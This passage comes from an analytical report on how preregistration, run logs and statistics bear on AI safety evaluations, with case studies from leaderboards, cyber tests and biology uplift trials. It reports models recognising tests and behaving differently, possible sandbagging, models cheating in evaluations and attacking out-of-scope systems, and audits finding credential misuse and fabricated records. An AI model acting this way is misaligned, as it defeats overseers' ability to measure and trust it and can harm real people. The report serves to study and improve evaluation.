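Ongchoco and colleagues replied that they had reported every registered study, including a larger replication, and that such tests raise false alarms when critics choose which papers to examine. Seven p-values are also very few to draw a curve from. The critique accepts that its tests don't identify what went wrong or show that the findings are false. It calls for an independent replication, which would be far more informative than another test on the same seven p-values.

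These methods have limited use for AI safety tests. They need a series of similar results, whereas a developer often reports one or two for each danger. They are also designed to detect an excess of positive findings, whereas a developer usually hopes for negative ones. A reader could check for too few alarms instead, but would need many results. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, 40 honestly reported tests of harmless models would produce no alarms about 13% of the time.

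### Private runs of AI evaluations

Some comparisons are easier for an AI evaluation than for a drug trial, because software can check whether a score came from the registered questions, prompts and token limit. The main difficulty is confirming that the evaluation was registered before it was run. A drug trial needs patients, hospitals and an ethics committee, so many outsiders know when it began. But a developer can run many benchmarks on its own machines in an afternoon, at little cost and without leaving a public trace. This makes it very easy to run an evaluation before registering it, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

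The best-known example of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model and ranks them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled these contests from January to March 2025. They found that a few companies were testing many versions of a model in private, and that the site let them publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of both.)

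To see how much luck could contribute, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap isn't surprising, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would have benefited. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. In practice, a company's versions differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score is partly choosing a better model.

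The team's simulation suggests larger gains, but the paper describes it inconsistently, giving about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers in the original plot were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. It also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this misses the point, since a company can still see all the scores before choosing which model to release.

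A company that enters many versions and picks the one with the highest score gains an advantage if the scores contain any luck, though the advantage would shrink if the released model's score then changed with new votes. According to The Decoder, LMArena disputes that entering many versions automatically brings an advantage.

Singh and colleagues could count the private versions only because the tests took place on a public website. When outsiders can't count hidden versions, they can still calculate how many a developer could have tried before its model's lead over another stopped being statistically significant. Yang and Chen (2026) do this in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* On one leaderboard, they found that only 3 of 394 leads between neighbouring models were significant even assuming developers had tried no versions in private. One of those three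 would no longer be significant if the developer had tried three versions.

The permitted number of hidden versions depends on how closely their scores are correlated, which outsiders can't observe. Even when researchers can test the models, they can easily use the wrong correlation. In one model family, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 for the overall score that determines the ranking. They therefore give a curve showing the permitted number for each possible correlation.

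A reader can do the same calculation when the developer reports that the model lacks the capability. With the fixed test from the second section, confidence in that conclusion stays above 90% if the developer tried two independent set-ups and reported the lower score, but not if it tried three and reported the lowest.

### Keeping a record of every run

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including scores for private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The site could do this because it runs all the tests itself. When a developer tests its own model, no independent party runs the tests, so outsiders need another way to learn which tests were run.

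| Remedy | What outsiders can learn | How a developer could still hide a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete run log | Every logged run and its score | Run the test with logging turned off |
| Outside register of all runs | How many declared runs took place, and when | Use a copy of the questions that the registrar doesn't control |
| Deposit with a government institute or outside evaluator | That a third party received the plan on a certain date | Run the test before depositing the plan |
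| Published hash | That the plan existed in exactly this form by a certain date | Run the test before publishing the hash |

A cryptographic hash, the file fingerprint mentioned in the first section, lets a developer commit to a plan without showing it to anyone. An algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a different one. There is no known practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a different file that gives the same string. The developer publishes the string before testing, in a public place where it can't alter the date. After testing, it releases the plan so that anyone can check it against the string.

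Outsiders may be able to guess a short plan from its hash. Someone who knew that the file contained only a pass mark could hash every number from 0 to 100 and look for a match, so the developer should add a long random string to the file. A dishonest developer could also publish one hash for a pass mark of 30% and another for 50%, then reveal whichever plan suited the score. Readers should ask to see the plan behind every hash the developer has published.

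A hash can't rule out earlier runs, because it is computed only from the contents of the file. A developer could try ten set-ups, write a plan for the one with the lowest score, publish the plan's hash and then repeat the test. The hash would be valid, and the report would match the plan.

A run log is a more direct way to check for earlier runs. The testing software can record the time, model, prompt and score of every run, and can include a hash of each entry in the next one so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. The developer would also need to publish the latest hash regularly, because otherwise it could delete entries and rebuild the chain undetected. But the log is complete only if every test goes through the same software, and outsiders usually can't confirm that.

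An outside register is most useful when the registrar also controls something the developer needs. In the example registration, an outsider holds the 200 test questions, so the developer can't run them in secret. With a public benchmark, the developer already has the questions, and the register depends on the developer's honesty. One team described in the first section registered before the model existed, but a developer can hardly do that, because it has early versions of its own model long before release.

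Deposit suits plans whose details could help an attacker. The institute or evaluator can read the full plan, point out vague parts in time for them to be fixed, and later compare the plan with the report. The public has to trust that the institute or evaluator did this, and it needs enough staff, since this kind of comparison took COMPare up to seven hours per trial. The developer can also publish a hash of the deposited plan, so that another body with access to the plan can confirm that nobody has replaced it.

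Even with all four remedies, a developer could have privately run a public benchmark before registering. The pilot history in the registration should therefore count those runs too. The developer could lie, but reporting a false number is riskier than reporting none, because any employee who saw the unreported runs could contradict it.

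## What registration cannot repair in an AI evaluation

A developer can follow an honest plan exactly, declare every pilot run, and still reach the wrong conclusion about its model. This risk is much greater when the evaluation finds nothing.

### Finding a capability and failing to find one

In December 2026, Britain's AISI reported that two OpenAI models had got through Zero Energy, a simulated company network the institute had spent five months building as its hardest cyberattack test. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Like the working exploit on a 500th attempt in the second section, this result is an existence proof. It shows what a model can do, and a registration would add almost nothing to it.

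A sceptic should instead check that the run was genuine and that luck can't explain it. Luck won't get a model through a whole network, but it can produce a few extra correct answers on a multiple-choice test. A high benchmark score is therefore not quite an existence proof, and registration still helps show that the evaluators didn't pick it from many scores. A demonstration also covers only the task the model did. Zero Energy had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

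AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this is true of all capability tests, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do. A claim that a model lacks a capability therefore depends on how hard the testers searched for it.

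A claim that a model rarely succeeds at a task needs many attempts to support it, and registration cannot make up for too few. In May 2026, UK AISI described tests in which a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed it before. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time. Even if a model failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

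A developer's claim that its model is no more capable than a rival's depends on how hard it searched for each model's capabilities, and it can make its own model look harmless by searching harder on the rival's. It can also mistake a noisy comparison for a tie. Suppose one model solves 12 of 100 tasks and the other solves 10 of 100 different ones. The difference isn't significant, but its 90% interval runs from about −5 to +9 percentage points, so the first model could easily be well ahead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends an equivalence test, which supports "no difference" only if the whole interval lies within limits set beforehand. With limits of 5 points either way, this comparison would fail the test. Registration helps here by fixing the limits and the effort spent on each model.

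### Weak elicitation and the wrong task

Barnett and Thiergart give an example of weak elicitation. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a security benchmark. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. Registering the original set-up would not have made the 5% result any less misleading about what the model could do.

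Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. This seems too pessimistic about misuse. They note that evaluators only have to be better than attackers at eliciting a capability, and that they may have advantages such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to fine-tune. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights. If the evaluators have also measured how often their method misses a capability, failing to find it can be fairly strong evidence that it is absent, as in the numerical example in the second section.

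This argument is harder to answer when a model acts on its own. The model might use abilities that testers failed to bring out, or it might sandbag, deliberately doing badly in tests. Evaluators can fine-tune a model to counter sandbagging, but only on tasks where people can supply examples of good work, which rules out attacks that nobody has thought of.

Even a test that elicits a model's abilities well can use a poor proxy for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers first check whether results on the proxy explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. This would be better than choosing proxies by intuition, but the threshold is low. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and leaves up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers also can't check the proxy against the dangerous task itself.

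### Models that recognize a test

A preregistered plan can fix every word of a prompt without controlling what the model thinks the test is about. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar situations from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). One might have expected the reverse, because the models mentioned that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

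The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When they guessed correctly that it was about heeding warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because ignoring an unexpected warning then looked like the right answer. An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen supports this explanation. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation didn't significantly change their performance, but telling them the right purpose improved it substantially, and telling them the wrong one substantially reduced it.

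Other tests probably make models look better than they are. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a quick and tentative experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

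Readers can't correct a score for the effect of evaluation awareness unless the developer measures it. Anthropic reported that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card contains little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A registration could commit evaluators to running the same tasks with and without an obvious cue that they are tests, and to publishing both scores. If the scores differed as much as Fable 5.2's did, readers would know not to treat either as the rate in ordinary use.

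More realistic tests also help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment that no tested model could reliably tell from real use. But that result is from April 2026, and OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An unchanged plan that reuses last year's test can therefore produce a less valid result this year.

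Bad behaviour in a test remains important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often justified attacks by reasoning that the targets weren't real, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Such behaviour shows what a model will do in some circumstances, but Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason not to assume that the model behaves this way equally often in real use.

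### Models that cheat on tasks

A single success doesn't prove that a model can do a task if the model found the answer in a leaked file. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the scope of the task or against its rules. All five models that AISI checked in its 2026 cyber tests tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that weren't part of the exercise.

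These rates count attempts to cheat rather than successes, and the true rates could be higher because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI also reads transcripts by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. It can't rely on asking the models, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is not much more help, since The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases.

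Some newer models seem to cheat less. In tests by the startup Gray Swan, covered in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra but 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan and AISI used different tasks, so their rates aren't comparable. Very low rates also deserve some caution, because in peralice's experiment Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments peralice built to tempt it, but did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming task.

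Cheating can make a model look less capable as well as more capable. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the model completes half the time.

| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
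| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If METR had registered its standard method, readers would have known that it didn't choose 11.3 hours after seeing the alternatives. The figure could still be too low, because the method counts runs where the model took a shortcut as failures, and the model might have managed some of those tasks without one. But leaving those runs out left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors.

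### Results about models that have been replaced

The Cooling Tower result came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, only a month after the model's launch. By then, the earlier tests accurately described a version that was already out of date. A finding that a model can do something is more likely to hold for later versions than a finding that it can't, because later versions usually keep the abilities of earlier ones and add to them.

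*Frontier Lag* found that the median academic paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, on an index of general capability. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap is growing by about 4 points a year. The 10.45-point figure depends heavily on estimated test dates, since only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the testing took place. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Readers may not notice either gap, because about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

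Uplift studies have a particular problem because they can take months. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using older studies to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and saving new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worryingly high. This is sensible for minor updates, but the prediction is least reliable for a model that has improved in some new way. A simpler precaution is to state in the registration when each all-clear will expire, such as after any further training of the model or a set rise in its benchmark scores.

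### When testers find a better method midway

Following a plan too rigidly can lead evaluators to wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Suppose the evaluators in the earlier laboratory example have run their six registered set-ups, and the best scored 18% on the 200 test questions. The top of its 95% interval is 23%, below the 30% limit, so the decision rule allows release with ordinary safeguards. Then a tester reading the transcripts notices that the search tool has been returning only the first page of each document, and once the tool is fixed, the model scores 52%.

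If the evaluators ignore the second score because it wasn't in the plan, they will release the model based on a result they know is wrong. If they report only the second score, readers can't tell how much tuning went into it. They should report both scores and test the improved set-up again on questions that nobody on the team has seen.

| Result | Score | 95% interval | What it is good for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
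| Best registered set-up, 200 questions | 18% | 13% to 23% | Comparing this model with others tested in the same way |
| Improved set-up, same 200 questions | 52% | 45% to 59% | Showing that the registered set-ups missed much of the ability |
| Improved set-up, 100 new questions | 46% | 36% to 56% | Estimating the ability and choosing the safeguards |

The 18% now deserves no weight as evidence that the model lacks the ability. It was reassuring only because readers expected the registered set-ups to find the ability if it was there, and those set-ups missed it. The 52% deserves a lot of weight as a warning but less as an exact measurement, because the tester found the fault by studying answers to those same questions. The 46% avoids that problem, and the top of its interval is above 50%, so the developer has to use the stricter safeguards until an uplift study shows otherwise. If there is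 no time to get new questions, the developer should act on the 52%, at least where a wrong release would do far more harm than a delay.

To support a claim about progress, the evaluators would also have to run the improved set-up on the older model. Otherwise they might credit the newer model with a gain that came from the better search tool. If the repair had raised the score only from 18% to 19%, the all-clear would have become slightly stronger, because the evaluators would have looked harder and still found little.

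A staged plan can require another attempt after a low score, but it can't name a method that nobody has thought of yet. It can include a general rule that any genuine improvement in elicitation counts towards the decision as soon as someone finds it. A correction that lowers the score needs stricter checks, because developers usually hope for a lower score. If the evaluators discover that some answers had leaked, they should publish the corrected score next to the original, but base the safeguards on the original until an outsider has confirmed the leak.

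### The case for exploring without a plan

Some of the most important findings come from tests designed to measure something else. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that while AISI was measuring Mythos 5's hacking skill, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. An analysis limited to whether the model had found the hidden data would have missed these actions. Barnett and Thiergart raise the related problem of threats that evaluators haven't imagined, which no list of registered tests can cover.

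Red-teamers deliberately look for behavior that nobody predicted. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditors, AI agents with a large computing budget, caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. A plan that listed every attack in advance would have hindered them.

Red-teaming can't show how common a problem is. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports OpenAI's caution that audit results depend on the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how often a failure happens in real use. Vaccaro and colleagues add that red-teamers usually stop once they get a harmful answer. They rarely check whether someone could act on it, or could have found equally useful information with a search engine.

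Evaluators can register the claim they are testing, the time and access they will have, and what they will publish, and still be free to explore. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is doing part of this at OpenAI. Apollo has named four claims to assess, including that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not get models to work covertly against their developers. Its six-person team has four months, can choose its attacks as it goes, and will report which questions it couldn't assess. Readers can judge the search by its size and access if the team finds nothing, and if it does find something, it can register a follow-up on new scenarios to estimate how often the behavior happens.

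Developers could use the label "exploratory" as an excuse to dismiss bad news. Because red-teamers keep looking until something goes wrong, the label is a good reason to doubt a rate or an explanation, but not to doubt that the model did what the transcript records.

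## A preregistered biology trial and how forecasters responded to it

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Active Site preregistered the trial, and a separate team asked forecasters to predict the result, so it is probably the best example so far of what preregistration adds to a real safety result.

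### How the trial worked

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had spent no more than two weeks doing this sort of laboratory work. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. The team then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, and each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

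The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The team blocked AI tools for the internet group. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of each goal, but no instructions on how to reach it.

The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The registered main outcome was the share of people who completed all three. Making a virus would require all three skills, so the team counted anyone who completed only two as having failed.

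The team filed its registration before the participants started. It registered a fuller statistical plan when the trial was under way or just finished, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. Two couriers who knew the group assignments collected the samples and mixed them together, so the scientists grading them couldn't tell which group each sample came from. The team assigned participants to groups using public random numbers, published at a time fixed in the registration, so that nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient split.

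### The results

| Outcome | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 0.290 |

The tests were one-sided, checking only for an advantage in the AI group, which is why P is so high for the two outcomes where that group did worse.

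The AI group did better on three of the four secondary outcomes, but none of the differences was significant. The cell culture result came close, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, at 80% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). The team had planned this smaller analysis as support for the main one. It chose not to correct for testing four tasks because, it argued, each measures a different skill. The usual correction would require a P below 0.0125, which this result does not meet.

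### Departures from the registration

Hong and colleagues disclose several changes to their registered plan. One replaced the z-test, a simple test for comparing two percentages that is unreliable when very few people succeed, with Fisher's exact test. This doesn't matter for the main outcome, where the AI group was behind anyway. But by a rough calculation, the z-test in its simplest form gives a P of about 0.04 for cell culture, so a defensible change of method turned a significant result into a non-significant one. Readers would have good reason to question the change if the team had known the groups' results at the time, but the team was still blinded and couldn't have known which group the change would favour.

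The team also cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. It did so after the participants had finished but before unblinding, because it had given them too little starting material to make the original target realistic. The new threshold was a good deal easier. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded at virus production, but only 10 reached the registered "milestone", which was supposed to be an intermediate step on the way to success. (The milestone and the final outcome use different measurements, so this isn't a contradiction.)

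This change also affects the main outcome, which includes virus production. Blinding prevented the team from choosing a threshold to favor one group, but the new threshold could still have hidden or created a difference by accident. Reporting the main result under both thresholds would show whether it did.

The other changes look minor. On the second day, the team relaxed a pipetting test that was keeping too many people from starting the main tasks. It also eased one requirement for DNA assembly before anyone had submitted a sample. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so most of the trial tested slightly older models.

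### How much the trial could have detected

The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But only nine people succeeded overall. Five of them were in the internet group, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes, or 17%, for a significant result.

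Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The real chances of detection may be lower, because Fisher's test is conservative when successes are rare.

A different registration might have prevented this. The team could see the overall success rate without knowing who was in which group, so it could have registered a rule to switch to a less demanding main outcome if fewer than, say, 10% of all participants were on course to finish. Nobody could use such a rule to pick a favourable result, because the overall rate doesn't show which group is ahead.

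### The trend in favour of AI

Many of the other measures suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, the AI group would lead on at least 21 of the 22 steps in about one in 180,000 trials.

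The steps are far from independent, though. Someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a group that starts more often has an advantage on all the later steps. The same people also attempted all the tasks. The 21 leads are therefore closer to four overlapping pieces of evidence than 21 separate ones.

The list of steps also differed from the registered milestones. For virus production, it included a step that required more than 5% on a measure, while the registered milestone required more than 25%. The AI group was ahead at the 5% threshold, but at the registered threshold ten people in each group succeeded, which made the AI group's success rate very slightly lower. The AI group led on the milestones for the other three tasks, but none of those differences was significant.

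After seeing the data, the team also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that the effect was positive. This is a sensible way to use sparse data, but the team tried several models, so the result is better treated as a careful estimate than as a test that AI passed.

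### How people read the mixed result

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for the public, emphasizes the trend more and reports a lead on 16 of 17 steps, apparently counting only the core tasks. Right after the main result, it gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for AI's effect, which readers could easily mistake for the interval from the registered analysis. The range comes from the model fitted afterwards, and the registered interval is much wider, at 0.24 to 2.62.

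*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. That fairly describes the published studies, but it could suggest that they contradict each other. A small benefit would explain both the null result and the trend.

In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, calls the result very informative for two reasons. It surprised most experts and led some of them to lower their estimates of risk, and it established how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. That baseline would make it easier to interpret a future trial that found an increase of, say, 15 percentage points. Righetti thinks the trial suggests that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone.

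But Righetti warns against relying on the trial alone. It covers one kind of threat, and it may underestimate what people could do once they were skilled at using the models or had better tools built on them. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark. Finding staff was harder, since the trial took four people more than a year.

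Righetti also found it very useful to have predictions on record before the results came out. Without them, experts could have said they had expected the null result all along.

### What forecasters predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute collected the predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Before seeing the results, they each predicted how many people in each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

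| | Internet only | AI and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. None of the differences between them was statistically significant.

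The median forecast from every group of forecasters was too high for both arms of the trial, and the error was much larger for the arm with AI. Hong and colleagues cite other research finding that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science too. The forecasters expected many participants to complete all three tasks, so the difficulty of this outcome wasn't obvious in advance. That helps to answer a cynic who might think the team chose such a demanding outcome to avoid finding an effect.

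### How far the forecasters changed their minds

In the survey, the forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

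A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is what Bayes' rule would give for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The forecasters' other answers suggest that this small change was reasonable, even though the result surprised most of them and psychologists have been found to change their beliefs too little after replications. The forecasters also considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. That would have raised their median estimate only to 0.7%, presumably because an outbreak depends on much more than laboratory skill.

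For example, suppose someone thinks that a fivefold benefit and no benefit are equally likely, and puts the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% in the first case and 0.3% in the second, for an overall estimate of 0.5%. Proof that there was no benefit would lower that estimate only to 0.3%, and the real trial was far from conclusive.

The survey shows how people responded to the result, not to its registration, since nobody saw the same result from an unregistered trial.

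The effect of the trial's findings on the forecasts is uncertain, because the forecasters also saw each other's predictions and had three months of other news about AI. Their estimates of the outbreak risk moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues attribute to both the findings and the shared predictions. Some forecasters probably just moved towards the group.

The forecasters thought the null result might change with newer models. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with such models in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

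### Computer-based tasks and a smaller laboratory study

Another study of novices, with many of the same AI models, reached a much more alarming conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, with or without AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

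Zhang and colleagues mention no registration when they describe the study's design and statistics, and they made several changes during the study. They stopped collecting answers for one benchmark early because some participants had found its questions online. They added a new AI model halfway through. On the longest task, they accidentally left out part of the instructions and had to drop 3 of the 10 grading criteria for one section. Each of these changes has a reasonable explanation, but readers can't tell how many others there were.

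The lack of a registration probably matters less here than it usually would. Even the bottom of the interval is 2.63, and the AI group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. It would take a lot of selective analysis to produce that result if AI had no effect. A bigger concern is that ten people gave most of the answers, by a rough count from the paper's list of tasks. They also alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and a random order would have been safer.

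The exception among the eight benchmarks was the longest task, a virology problem lasting up to 13 hours. People without AI scored 58% and those with AI scored 53%, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, AI's main benefit may be in finding information, and someone who already has a good protocol would gain less. But they proposed that explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

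The two studies are compatible, because people can answer far more questions about laboratory work with AI and still fail when they have to keep cells alive for weeks. The contrast is a reason not to treat a benchmark score, preregistered or not, as a measure of what novices can do in a laboratory.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology lab tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had succeeded.

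Depending on whether they used the first attempt or the second, writers could report either the striking result that AI tripled the success rate or the reassuring one that the groups differed by a single person. Neither difference is close to statistically significant. In such a small study, the choice of attempt affects the headline more than AI does, and registering a main outcome would at least have fixed that choice in advance.

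Romero-Severson and colleagues had the opposite problem to Active Site's, because most people could do their task without AI. They argue that studies like theirs shouldn't rely on significance tests at all, since such studies will nearly always be too small and people vary too much. They would rather record in detail where each person gets stuck. This is good advice for a pilot, but an official who has to decide on safeguards needs an estimate of how much AI helps, and detailed observation of ten people can't provide one.

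### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study

Researchers had argued about a null result in this field two years earlier. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, the company's best model at the time. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. OpenAI said neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

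The conclusion depended on a correction for multiple comparisons, which protects against false alarms. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so someone who runs ten tests counts a result only if its P value is below 0.5%. But according to press coverage quoted in *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, a footnote in the study reported that GPT-4 did give participants a statistically significant advantage in total accuracy.

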